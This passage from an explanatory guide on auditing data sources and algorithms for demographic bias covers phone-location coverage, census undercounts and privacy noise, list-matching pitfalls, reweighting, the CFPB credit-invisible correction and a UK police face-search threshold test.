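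These figures depend on the database as well as the models, because a real restaurant missing from the database would count as an invention. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), a similar audit of restaurants, cafes and bars, compared its list of Google-listed venues with a second source and estimated that the list contained about half of all food businesses, counted broadly to include street stalls and hotel bars.

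### Comparing totals: SafeGraph and election day

SafeGraph releases only visit counts for each place, so Coston and colleagues needed places where someone else had counted the visitors and recorded their age and race. They used North Carolina polling places on the day of the 2018 general election. The state's voter files show who voted in person that day, and each voter's precinct determines their polling place.

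Linking the two sources lost most of the data. SafeGraph's matching service found 77.6% of the state's polling places among its own locations. The researchers then dropped places where the addresses did not match, where the service returned several candidates, or where they could not reconcile the precinct names. They also dropped schools, because ordinary traffic there varied too much from day to day. That left 558 polling places, 20.8% of the total, and 539,607 voters. These voters closely resembled the state's other election-day voters in age and race, which makes the losses less worrying.

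People also visit a library or fire station for other reasons, so the researchers subtracted ordinary traffic:

coverage of a place = (phones on election day − average of the day before and the day after) ÷ voters

Suppose SafeGraph recorded 30 phones at a community centre on election day, 8 the day before and 12 the day after. Ordinary traffic averages 10 phones across the days before and after, so the other 20 belong to voters. If 1,000 people voted there, coverage is 2%. In the real data, which were very noisy, polling places with about 20 extra phones had between 300 and 2,300 voters, so coverage ranged from about 1% to 7%.

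Coston and colleagues ranked the polling places by coverage and by the make-up of their voters, then measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Coverage had a correlation of −0.14 with the share of voters over 65 and −0.11 with the share who were not white. Both correlations are weak, which is unsurprising in such noisy data, and either could come from differences between the buildings instead of the voters. For example, if older people tended to vote in places with little ordinary traffic, imperfect subtraction of that traffic could create a correlation.

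As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays in October and November. They took each day's extra phones, divided them by the number of election-day voters, and correlated the result with those voters' age and race. Nobody was voting on those days, so any correlation had to come from chance or from lasting features of the buildings. For both age and race, the correlation was more negative on election day than on any of the other 40 days. That gives a p-value of 1/41, or 0.024, the smallest the test can produce with 40 comparison days. When the researchers considered age and race together, the p-value was again 1/41 for age but 2/41, or 0.049, for race, because one ordinary weekday had a race effect at least as negative as election day's.

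This placebo test cannot detect a problem that occurs only on election day. If the places where older people vote are closed to non-voters that day, subtracting ordinary traffic removes visitors who never came, so older voters look undercounted. Coston and colleagues consider this unlikely because most polling places are public buildings, but they cannot test it.

To show the practical effect, they split the polling places at the median share of voters over 65 and at the median share of non-white voters, then compared each group of polling places' share of the phone traffic with its share of the actual voters.

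| Polling places | Share of voters | Share of phone traffic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 25% | 33% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 35% | 33% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 18% | 19% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 21% | 13% | −37% |

A health department that distributed masks in proportion to phone traffic would send 37% too few to the places with older, less white populations. An audit that split places by age alone, or by race alone, would have found a shortfall of about 18%. The gap is largest where the two attributes combine, as in the face-classification results for darker-skinned women.

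Coston and colleagues stress that these results describe polling places, not individual voters. A polling place with many older voters could have low coverage because SafeGraph misses its younger voters. The audit leaves out people who didn't vote, and it is hard to repeat because polling places change and someone has to link them to precincts largely by hand in each state.

### Why SafeGraph's own check found no problem

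SafeGraph's check used census demographics for the neighbourhoods where phones spent the night, so it could not detect coverage gaps between residents of the same neighbourhood. Coston and colleagues identified other ways the check could miss a gap.

Errors can cancel out in national totals. SafeGraph itself reported some neighbourhoods with four times as many phones as residents. If many members of an undercounted group live in those neighbourhoods, the extra phones can make up for missing phones elsewhere. Assigning phones to neighbourhoods by night-time location also puts night-shift workers in the wrong neighbourhood.

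Finally, SafeGraph checked one attribute at a time. Suppose the data have these coverage rates in a population of 1,000 white and 1,000 non-white people:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% of 400 | 8% of 600 | 9.6% |
| Non-white | 9% of 700 | 5% of 300 | 7.8% |

At any given age, coverage is 3 points lower for non-white people than for white people. The overall gap is only 1.8 points because a larger share of non-white people are young, and the data cover young people better. North Carolina's voters had this pattern, with younger voters at polling places that had more non-white voters.

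### Phone data from different sources

In *One country, multiple portraits*, Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026) compared two phone datasets with Mexico's 2020 census in all 2,478 municipalities. One counted Facebook app users who had location sharing turned on. The other came from Veraset, a company that combines location data from many apps. For each municipality, the researchers divided the number of users who seemed to live there by the number of residents.

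Facebook covered a much larger share of the population than Veraset and covered it more evenly. Its Gini coefficient, where zero means equal coverage everywhere, was 0.12, compared with 0.28 for Veraset. A municipality with ten times as many residents had about 2.2 times the coverage in Veraset, but only about 7% more in Facebook. Veraset's gaps were mostly associated with internet access, phone use, income, education and car ownership, while Facebook's were more closely associated with population size and age structure.

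Neighbouring municipalities also tended to have similar gaps, especially in Veraset's data. Adding neighbours' coverage to a model that already included local income, age and internet access improved its predictions for both datasets. An auditor could use this to estimate coverage in places without a recent census.

Researchers often check phone data by confirming that user counts are roughly proportional to population across large regions. Cabrera and colleagues warn that two datasets can both pass this check while missing different places. Processing after collection also affects the published figures. Meta removes any count below 10 users to protect privacy, which can lower apparent coverage in sparsely populated areas even where people use the app.

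The poorest people are not always the least covered. In *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, Ferres and Gauvin (2026) studied Santiago using 2016 call records from one of Chile's three largest carriers. The richest of five socioeconomic groups made up 31.1% of the census population but 14.4% of the phone users. The data included 2.2% of that group, compared with 6.9% of the next richest group, which had the best coverage. Chile had more mobile subscriptions than people at the time, so the gaps reflect who used this carrier for regular voice calls.

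The size of this gap is uncertain, because the two counts define the groups differently. The carrier labelled its customers using salary information, while the census shares come from an index of neighbourhoods. Ferres and Gauvin also compared all phone users in each district with its total population, which requires no salary labels, and found lower coverage in districts with more lower-income residents. This seems to point the other way. Both results could be true if the carrier's customers in rich districts were mostly not rich themselves. But the same pattern would appear if the census index put some people in the top group whom the carrier put in the second.

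### Reweighting to population totals

An auditor or researcher who knows which groups a dataset undercounts can weight the people in it to compensate. The simplest weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. In Santiago, each user in the richest group would count as 31.1 ÷ 14.4 = 2.16 people, and each user in the next group as 15.7 ÷ 23.1 = 0.68.

Simple weights become unreliable when analysts split people by many attributes at once, because some combinations contain few users or none. Ferres and Gauvin therefore used *multilevel regression and poststratification*, a method pollsters developed for unrepresentative surveys. They used it to estimate people's radius of gyration, which is roughly how far they travel from the centre of their usual area.

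1. They fitted a regression that predicts this distance from socioeconomic group, gender, month, whether it is a weekday, and municipality. Municipalities with few users borrow information from the others, which pulls their estimates towards the average.
2. They used it to predict the distance for each combination of census district, socioeconomic group and gender, 3,282 combinations in all.
3. They averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of residents in that combination:

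estimate = sum of (residents × predicted distance) ÷ total residents

The average fell about 17%, from 24.2 km to 20.2 km. Ferres and Gauvin note that only part of this comes from reweighting. The regression uses the logarithm of distance, and converting an average of logarithms back to kilometres gives a lower figure than an ordinary average. For two people who travel 5 km and 45 km, the ordinary average is 25 km and the converted one is 15 km. Applying the simple census weights to the original group averages gives about 24.9 km, slightly higher than the unweighted figure. That calculation ignores district and gender, but it suggests that the conversion may account for much of the fall.

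Another version of the model, for researchers who don't know users' socioeconomic group, used only municipality, month and type of day. Its overall estimate, 19.4 km, was close to the full model's. But it estimated 18.2 km for the poorest group, compared with 14.4 km in the full model, because it predicted the same travel distance for poor residents as for their richer neighbours.

Every version of this method assumes that the people in the data resemble the missing members of their own group. Suppose 20% of people over 75 carry a smartphone and leave home six times a week, while the other 80% go out twice. The true average is 2.8 outings a week, but weighting the phone owners up to the size of the whole group still gives 6. In Santiago, the researchers kept only users who averaged at least one call a day, at a time when many people were moving to messaging apps. If light callers travel differently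 from heavy callers of the same group, district and gender, the weights cannot correct for the difference.

The method has a similar problem with poorly measured people. A call record shows a person's location only when they make or receive a call, so someone who calls rarely can seem to travel less than they do. If a group is absent from the data, a model can only estimate that group's behaviour from other groups, and the data can't be used to test the estimate.

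Larger weights also make estimates noisier. By a standard approximation, 1,000 users weighted to match Santiago's five groups are about as informative as 810 drawn in the right proportions. The researcher must also know the make-up of the people in the data, and Coston and colleagues point out that people who use SafeGraph's visit counts often don't. They suggest the company could publish counts already adjusted for the estimated profile of its phone users, but doubt that this would correct for the extra shortfall in places that are both older and less white.

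Reweighting can improve an estimate about a population, but it doesn't help the people missing from the data. Experian could weight its Hispanic records to match the census and perhaps estimate that group's average income well, but an identity check would still find no record for a Hispanic voter who isn't in its data.

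## When the reference population is wrong

Dividing by an outside population count that leaves people out makes a platform's coverage look better than it is. If the count misses a larger share of one group than of another, the measured gap between them also changes, and can even reverse. The US census is the best-documented case, because the Census Bureau measures its own errors.

### Unequal undercount in the 2020 census

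After the census, the bureau runs a Post-Enumeration Survey, which samples households independently of the census and matches the people found to census records. Suppose the census correctly counted 900 residents of a district, and 171 of the 190 people surveyed there match a census record. The census reached 90% of the people surveyed, and if it reached the same share of all residents, the district has 900 ÷ 0.90 = 1,000 residents.

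If the census also counted 30 of those residents twice, its published total would be 930, a *net undercount* of 7%, although it missed 10% of residents. Net figures can therefore hide a lot of error. According to the US Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), the national total was 0.24% too low, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the bureau estimated that the census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly. Duplicates, other wrong entries and records that the bureau filled in statistically made up for almost all of them in the total.

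These errors did not cancel within each group. The table shows the net error for five groups and what an auditor would find if a platform truly reached 80% of every one of them. The calculation is

apparent coverage = true coverage ÷ (1 + census error)

| Group | Census error | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | +2.62% | 78.0% |
| Non-Hispanic white | +1.64% | 78.7% |
| Black | −3.30% | 82.7% |
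| Hispanic | −4.99% | 84.2% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native, on reservations | −5.64% | 84.8% |

A census undercount can make a group look better served than others when it is actually worse served. Suppose the platform reaches 80% of white residents and 76% of Hispanic residents. Dividing by the census counts gives 78.7% and 80.0%, so a 4-point gap against Hispanic residents becomes a 1-point gap in their favour. With the same census errors, an audit would find equal coverage if the platform reached 80% of white residents and 74.8% of Hispanic residents.

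Comparisons over time have the same weakness. The 2010 census undercounted Hispanic people by 1.54% and overcounted white people by 0.83%. If the platform's true coverage was 80% for white people and 76% for Hispanic people in both 2010 and 2020, an audit based on the 2010 census would have found 79.3% and 77.2%. An audit based on the 2020 census would have found higher coverage for Hispanic people than for white people.

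The error also varies by state. The survey detected undercounts in six states and overcounts in eight, according to the bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* reports an undercount of 4.78% in Tennessee and an overcount of 6.79% in Hawaii. Measured against the census counts, a platform that reached half the residents of each state would appear to reach 52.5% in Tennessee and 46.8% in Hawaii.

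Some of the census's demographic detail is estimated. For about 3.4% of the people in the household count, the bureau had no usable individual answers, so it filled in characteristics such as age and race statistically. Too many people in the 2020 data also have ages ending in 0 or 5, probably because whoever completed the form rounded. An auditor who compares users aged 18 to 24 with users aged 25 to 34 will therefore be using a census total for the older group that includes some 23- and 24-year-olds.

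### Privacy noise and old figures

The bureau deliberately added random errors to most 2020 counts below the state level so that nobody could work out individual answers. These errors matter little for a city but can be large relative to the count of a small group in a small area. Suppose a neighbourhood has 40 Hispanic residents and 20 of them use a platform, so coverage is 50%. If the published count is 10 too high or 10 too low, measured coverage is 40% or 67%.

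Those two results average 53%, because an undercount raises the result more than an equal overcount lowers it. The auditor should therefore add up the counts across areas before dividing. Across 100 such neighbourhoods, independent errors of 10 typically add up to about 100 people out of 4,000, or 2.5%. But the errors are not fully independent, because published counts can't be negative and the adjustments that ensure this tend to push the smallest counts up. A group that is sparse everywhere may therefore look larger, and worse covered, than it is.

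Noise in the population counts can also make coverage seem to fall as an area's Black share rises, even if the platform reaches everyone equally. When noise raises an area's count of Black residents, it raises the area's Black share and lowers its apparent coverage, which creates a false trend across many small areas. Taking the denominator from one source and the area's racial make-up from another avoids the problem, as long as the two sources' errors are unrelated.

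Future small-area figures may have gaps instead of noise. Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* that the Trump administration banned the privacy method used for the 2020 census in summer 2026, leaving the Census Bureau to use an older method or withhold data. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warns in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that the restrictions could also reduce what the bureau publishes from its annual American Community Survey. If the bureau withholds mostly small counts, an auditor who drops areas with missing counts will lose the places where a group is scarcest.

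Census figures also go out of date. If a city's Hispanic population has grown by 10% since 2020, a platform that reaches 76% of today's Hispanic residents will seem to reach 88% when measured against the 2020 count, which leaves out both the growth and the residents the census missed. The bureau's yearly population estimates allow for births, deaths and migration, but they build on earlier census data and can repeat its errors.

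### A list that misses the same people as the platform

Looking up named people avoids the need for a total, but it assumes that people on the list are as likely to be on the platform as people who aren't. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults:

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the platform | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Not on the platform | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

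The auditor looks up the 500 people on the list and finds 400 of them, a match rate of 80%. True coverage is 60%. The match rate overstates coverage because the list and the platform tend to miss the same people, perhaps those who have just moved to the town or have no fixed address.

It may seem that the auditor could fix this by estimating the size of the population from the two lists. Biologists do something similar to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. The method, called *capture-recapture*, assumes that the platform's share of the list equals its share of the whole population N:

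400 ÷ 500 = 600 ÷ N, so N = 600 × 500 ÷ 400 = 750

The estimate of 750 people is 250 too low. Dividing the platform's 600 users by 750 gives 80%, the same as the match rate. This always happens because the estimate is calculated by assuming that the match rate is the true coverage, so capture-recapture cannot be used to check a match rate. The method also requires that neither list contain duplicates or people who have left, and that the auditor match records correctly.

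The size of the error depends on how strongly the lists overlap, which can be measured with an odds ratio. In the town, the odds of using the platform are 4 to 1 for people on the list (400 to 100) and 2 to 3 for everyone else (200 to 300), so the odds ratio is 4 ÷ 0.67 = 6. If the lists were unrelated, the ratio would be 1 and the number of people on neither would be 200 × 100 ÷ 400 = 50. For any other degree of overlap, the number on neither list is 50 times the odds ratio.

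| Odds ratio | People on neither | Population | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 725 | 83% |
| 1 | 50 | 750 | 80% |
| 2 | 100 | 800 | 75% |
| 4 | 200 | 900 | 67% |
| 6 | 300 | 1,000 | 60% |

Every row is consistent with the same two lists, so the auditor needs outside evidence to choose among the rows. The ratio can be below 1 if the list and the platform tend to include different people, as a landline directory and a video app for teenagers might.

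A gap in match rates between groups is misleading if the list and the platform overlap to different degrees in each group. Suppose the platform also covers 600 of 1,000 people in a second group, and the list again has 500 people, but being on the list is unrelated to being on the platform, so 300 people are on both. The match rate is 60%, and the audit reports a 20-point gap even though the platform covers the same share of both groups.

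### What this means for audits that use voter rolls

A voter roll leaves out people who are not citizens, have not registered or have recently moved, and a company that compiles records from addresses and accounts probably misses many of the same people. The Experian audit found records for 82% of white voters and 73% of Hispanic voters in its sample. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the roll lists 80% of white adults and 50% of Hispanic adults, and that Experian has records for 40% of the adults in each group who are not listed. It would then cover

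- white adults: 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 40% = 73.6%
- Hispanic adults: 0.5 × 73% + 0.5 × 40% = 56.5%

The gap is 17 points instead of 9. The audit is still right about registered voters, but it probably understates the gap for the whole population.

Coston and colleagues also note that the voters in their SafeGraph audit are older and whiter than the general population, so the link between demographics and coverage could be stronger among all residents than among voters. To extend the result beyond election day, they had to assume that the way people ended up in the sample did not distort that link. The assumption would fail if, for example, older voters left their phones at home when they went to vote but carried them at other times, while younger voters always carried theirs. Coston and colleagues think this is unlikely but would need another dataset to test it.

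The demographic labels on a voter roll can be wrong too. The SafeGraph audit used a commercial version of the roll, and companies that sell these files estimate a voter's race when the state has not recorded it. Coston and colleagues cite a Pew Research study of five such companies, in which the listed race was correct for 67% of Black voters and 72% of Hispanic voters. North Carolina asks voters for their race, so its file should be more accurate. In a state that doesn't ask, many Black voters would be counted in another group, and the measured gap would usually shrink.

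According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the Census Bureau uses the Post-Enumeration Survey to estimate the population by dual-system estimation, which is capture-recapture with the census as one list and the survey as the other. As with any pair of lists, the same people may be missing from both. People who avoid the census may also avoid the survey, and then the bureau underestimates the undercount.

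Evidence suggests that both the census and the survey miss some young children. The bureau also estimates the population from birth and death records and other data, a method called demographic analysis. In 2020, the survey put the undercount of children under five at 2.79%, while the middle estimate from demographic analysis was 5.4%. In 2010, the figures were 0.72% and 4.6%. The survey leaves out people in group housing such as college dormitories, but few young children live there. The gap more likely arises because parents who leave a baby off the census form also tend not to mention the baby to an interviewer. If some Hispanic households are similarly missing from both, the true Hispanic undercount is greater than 4.99%.

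### Accounts, devices and visitors

Errors in the numerator can be even larger. *Facebook's Ad Metrics Come Under Scrutiny Yet Again* (Meyer, 2017) describes a discrepancy that Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research Group, had pointed out. In 2017, Facebook's advertising tool offered a potential reach of 41 million people aged 18 to 24 in the United States, but census figures showed only 31 million. For ages 25 to 34, the figures were 60 million and 45 million. Dividing reach by population would give coverage of about 132% for the first group and 133% for the second.

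Facebook replied that its estimates were "not designed to match population or census estimates". They included travellers and relied on the ages users gave, the company said, as Marketing Dive reported. A 16-year-old who signed up with a false birth year would therefore count as a young adult. Meyer found similar excesses in Canada and the UK, but the UK comparison is also flawed because it compared Facebook's 2017 figure for people aged 20 to 24 with the 2011 census, when those people were about 14 to 18.

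Advertisers sued in 2018, arguing that Facebook presented an estimate of accounts as an estimate of people. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let their claim for damages proceed as a class action and stated that accounts had outnumbered people throughout the period in question. Businesses and clubs have accounts, some people have several, and some accounts are fake. The two sides disagreed about the size of the excess, which varied with each advertiser's target audience. The court did not decide whether Meta, Facebook's parent company, had committed fraud. Seven years into the case there had been no trial, and the district judge accused Meta of using a late request for arbitration to delay it, according to Courthouse News.

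Errors are easy to spot when coverage exceeds 100%, but harder to notice when the figure is plausible. Suppose a platform reaches 60% of group A and 70% of group B, but its users in group A average 1.25 accounts each and those in group B have one. Dividing accounts by residents gives 75% for group A and 70% for group B, which reverses the gap. Phone data have the same problem if richer people carry more devices, or if hotel guests make a poor seaside town seem well covered.

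### The "credit invisible" estimate

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used a wrong numerator for ten years. Its 2015 report, *Data point: Credit invisibles*, estimated that 26 million American adults were "credit invisible", meaning they had no record at a national credit reporting company. In June 2025, the CFPB announced that the figure "should be roughly cut in half", and the report's web page now has a note about the correction.

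The CFPB estimated the number of "credit invisible" adults by subtracting the number of people with credit records from the number of adults in the census. It estimated the number of people with records by scaling up a random sample of records. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explain that the sample had left out everyone whose record contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the CFPB counted these people as invisible even though they had records.

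The original report also made a smaller mistake in the other direction by counting people as having a credit record when their file held only inquiries, such as a lender's request to see it. Correcting that mistake alone would have raised the credit-invisible share of adults from 11.0% to 12.0%. Correcting both mistakes lowered it to 5.8%, or 13.5 million people, in 2010. The same method gave 2.7%, or 7 million people, for 2020.

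The effect of the mistake depends on how the figures are used. Most of the people who turned out to have records still had too little recent history for a credit score. The correction lowered the share of adults without a score only from 19.3% to 18.4%, so lenders who rely on scores faced much the same problem. But anyone who used the 26 million figure to plan for people with no record was planning for almost twice as many as there were.

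The comparison between racial groups is unresolved. The CFPB reported in 2015 that about 15% of Black and Hispanic consumers were credit invisible, compared with 9% of white consumers. Kambara and Luce did not redo those figures, but they say future work will cover differences between groups. Halving each share would be a mistake, because the omitted records may have been more common in one group. If Black consumers were more likely to have a file consisting only of debts in collection, their share should fall by more.

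Estimates made by subtraction are fragile because a small error in either count can be large compared with the remainder. Suppose the number of credit records for a group equals 97.3% of its census count, so that 2.7% seem to be invisible. If the census missed 5% of the group, the records cover only 92.4% of its true population, and the invisible share is 7.6%. Duplicate records also make the invisible share look too small. Credit companies sometimes hold part of a person's history in a separate file, and the CFPB tries to remove these fragments by discarding any record that disappears within four years, so it could not make its 2020 estimate until the end of 2024.

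### Checking and correcting the reference

A second reference population helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. A voter roll and a list of homeowners may both miss recent arrivals, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is complete. Birth records do not depend on whether a household fills in a form. For a single town, an auditor could visit a random sample of addresses and ask everyone there whether they use the platform, though the sample would still miss people who are hard to reach.

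Two good references can also disagree. For men aged 18 to 29, the Post-Enumeration Survey showed a census undercount of 2.25%, while two of the three versions of demographic analysis showed an overcount. For women of that age, the survey showed an undercount of 0.98%, while all three versions showed an overcount. The survey's omission of college dormitories may explain part of the disagreement. An auditor of a platform popular with young adults doesn't know whether the census count is too high or too low, and should calculate coverage under both assumptions.

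Comparing two platforms doesn't require census figures. Suppose platform X has 40,000 Hispanic users and 80,000 white users in a city, and platform Y has 30,000 and 80,000. Y's coverage of Hispanic residents relative to white residents is 25% lower than X's, whatever the city's true population. Cabrera and colleagues measured the coverage of two phone datasets against the same Mexican census. An error in one town's census count would change both coverage figures by the same proportion, so it can't explain the differences they found between the datasets. Census errors could still explain some of the similarity between neighbouring towns if those errors cluster by region.

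When an estimate of the census error exists, the auditor can correct the totals. If the census counted 50,000 Hispanic residents and missed 4.99% of them, the true number is 50,000 ÷ 0.9501, or about 52,600. A platform with 40,000 Hispanic users then covers 76% of them instead of 80%. The correction is rough, for several reasons:

- National error rates may not apply locally, as the state figures show.
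- The survey excludes people in group housing and remote parts of Alaska.
- The error rates for Black and Asian people include those who also reported another race, so the platform's own count has to include them too.

Because any correction is uncertain, the audit should also report how wrong the reference would have to be to erase the finding. Suppose a platform appears to cover 60% of white residents and 54% of Hispanic residents, a ratio of 0.90. The gap would disappear only if the census had overcounted Hispanic residents by 11% relative to white residents. The Census Bureau's estimates instead show a relative undercount of 6.5%, so the gap remains and the true ratio is closer to 0.84.

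If the figures were reversed, so that the platform appeared to cover 54% of white residents and 60% of Hispanic residents, correcting for the census error would shrink the Hispanic advantage from 11% to 4%. A further undercount of Hispanic residents, relative to white residents, of about 4% would erase it, which is possible if the survey misses some of the same people as the census. An auditor should not report the gap as evidence that the platform serves Hispanic residents better.

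The same test works for a list. In the voter-roll illustration, Experian's gap between white and Hispanic adults would vanish only if Experian had records for 74% of Hispanic adults who are not on the roll, a slightly higher share than for those who are. That is implausible, so the auditor can be confident of the gap's direction, though not its size. For accounts, the auditor can report how many accounts per person would be enough to erase the gap. In the earlier example, group A's apparent lead of 75% to 70% disappears if its members have just 7% more accounts each than the other group's.

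### Planning for the 2030 census

The Census Bureau's September 2026 proposal would drop the race and ethnicity questions and change the criteria for whom to count. In 2020, the bureau counted foreign citizens living in the United States where they usually slept. The new criteria, set out in the bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would exclude people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, whether or not they are in the country legally. The bureau could adopt either change without the other.

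Summaries of the proposal differ on how far the exclusion goes. The Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026) describes it as removing these people from the totals that determine each state's seats in Congress. *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026), a guide from the National Association of Counties, describes it as limiting the collection of census data to citizens and permanent residents. The difference could greatly change an audit's results. Suppose a city has 100,000 Hispanic adults, 20,000 of whom are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and a platform reaches 60,000 of the adults. If the published count leaves out those 20,000 but the platform's count of users does not, measured coverage rises from 60% to 75%.

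According to Schneider, the administration argues that dropping the demographic questions would protect privacy and improve response rates. The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026) replied in a joint comment that the form is very short and that people have shown they are willing to answer these questions. They also warned that governments would lose their only comparable, complete source of such data across states and localities. If response rates did improve, the overall total would be more accurate, but an auditor would still need another source for each group's share.

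The bureau's 2026 trial in Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina, may not predict response well. Its questionnaire included a citizenship question and took 40 minutes, compared with 10 for the usual form. In *Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city*, Schneider (2026) reports that some residents found it confusing or intrusive. If a citizenship question on the 2030 form led more immigrant households not to respond, the Hispanic undercount could grow, and platforms would appear to cover Hispanic residents better. The trial also tested mail carriers as census takers, but the Postal Service refused to let government inspectors directly observe part of that work, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026).

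Public comments on the proposal were due by 2 November, according to *The proposal* (2026), a page by Hands Off Our Census, which campaigns against it. NACo notes that the bureau has usually set its counting criteria through notices and that writing them into federal regulations would make them harder to change. Schneider expects lawsuits and says a new administration could revoke the rule after January 2029, more than a year before the census. Auditors may therefore not know until late in the decade whom their next reference population will include.

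## Measuring error rates: test data, true answers and thresholds

To measure error rates, an auditor needs a *test set*, a collection of cases whose true answers are known. A badly chosen test set can show a gap between groups where users experience none, or hide a real one.

### Building a test set

The test set needs enough truly negative and truly positive cases from each group, because the false positive rate is calculated only from the former and the false negative rate only from the latter. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a published research system that screens TikTok videos for content unsuitable for children. Only 200 of their 790 videos were harmless: 142 in Vietnamese, 46 in English and 12 whose language the software could not identify. The system wrongly flagged 9.9% of the harmless Vietnamese videos, 8.7% of the English ones and 16.7%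 of the unidentified ones. The last rate represents only two videos, and one more wrong flag would have raised it to 25%.

Auditors can collect existing cases and have people judge them, or create cases whose answers they already know. Existing posts are realistic, but the people judging them make mistakes. With recruited volunteers, the auditor knows who is in every photograph, though volunteers may pose more helpfully than real users do.

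Testing similar numbers of people from each group makes the groups' error rates about equally precise, and the auditor can weight the results afterwards to reflect each group's real share of the population. The groups should also match on other traits that affect errors, such as age, or the auditor could mistake an age gap for a racial one.

The negative cases have to be hard enough to produce errors. Face recognition software rarely confuses a young man with an old woman, so a test that pairs strangers at random will find few false matches in any group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* therefore compares photographs of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

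The test photographs also need to be as poor in quality as the ones the system handles in practice. According to NIST, failures to match two photographs of the same person depend strongly on image quality. Underexposure can raise the failure rate for dark-skinned people, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height can raise it for very tall or short people. Gaps between groups in false matches appear even with good photographs. A test that uses only studio portraits can therefore find a gap in false matches but miss one in failures to match.

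The developer should not have trained the system on the test cases, because a system can do well on faces from its training data and much worse on new ones.

### The police face-search test

British police can search for an unknown person's face among about 19 million custody photographs, and they run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The image of the unknown person may come from a security or doorbell camera, or from social media. The software returns the most similar faces, and trained staff compare them with that image by eye before an investigator pursues a lead.

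The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of that software, made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory (NPL) is the UK's national measurement institute. The test worked like this:

1. NPL used photographs of 401 people, taken in 2022 for an earlier test of another company's software. They came from agencies for actors and extras, and from the police cadets. By their own description, 98 were Asian, 111 Black, 168 white and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. Their ages ran from 12 to 76.
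2. Each person had about ten photographs, 3,914 in total. Some were in the style of a custody photograph and others came from a police-style phone, an ordinary camera or the person's own selfies.
3. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups.
4. For searches with a true match, NPL added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to the database and searched for the other 3,513 photographs.
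5. For searches without a true match, NPL searched for all 3,914 photographs, each time leaving that volunteer's own photograph out of the database.

Searching for nearly the same photographs with and without a true match in the database prevents differences between two sets of people from affecting the results. But the 3,914 trials aren't independent. Someone who resembles a person in the database may cause a false match in all ten of their photographs, so precision depends more on the number of volunteers than on the number of searches.

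NPL excluded comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins from the false positive results. When the software couldn't process a photograph, NPL counted the search as returning no match, which is also what an officer would see. Auditors building a similar test should check whether any volunteers have custody records, because a correct match with an old custody photograph would otherwise count as an error.

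### One threshold, unequal results

Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But it also returns up to 200 faces when the person isn't in the database, all of them wrong. A threshold limits these mistakes by returning only faces with a high enough similarity score.

| Threshold | True match found: Asian | Black | White | Wrong person returned: Asian | Black | White |
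|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

The first three results columns are shares of searches with a true match, and the last three are shares of searches without one. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it missed about one true match in eight for Black people and one in fifty for Asian people. At 0.8, it found nearly every true match for all three groups, but almost all of its false matches involved Asian and Black people. An auditor who tested only one of these thresholds would report either a gap in missed matches or a gap in false matches, but not both.

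At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had the highest false positive rate, 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, the software found the true match for 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. It seems to give Black women higher scores than Black men whether the match is right or wrong, so the same threshold is more lenient for the women. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes this as the core of the bias problem. A system generally uses one threshold for everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

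Different thresholds would not fully solve the problem here. Compared with white people, Black people had more missed matches at 0.9 and more false matches at 0.8. This suggests the software is worse at telling Black faces apart and also scores them on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, the gaps in missed and false matches were both small, but only on these photographs.

The ratio between groups is misleading at a threshold of 0.8, where the Black rate is about 140 times the white rate. The white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error, which suggests that it comes from one or two searches. The difference of 5.5 percentage points is more informative. NPL tested the main gaps at 0.8 and 0.9 for significance and found them larger than chance would readily explain.

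Three features of the test make it easier than police work:

- Photograph quality was generally good. The photographers retook pictures that were out of focus or showed closed eyes, and the volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart in the final images. Faces on security cameras are often blurred and seen from an angle.
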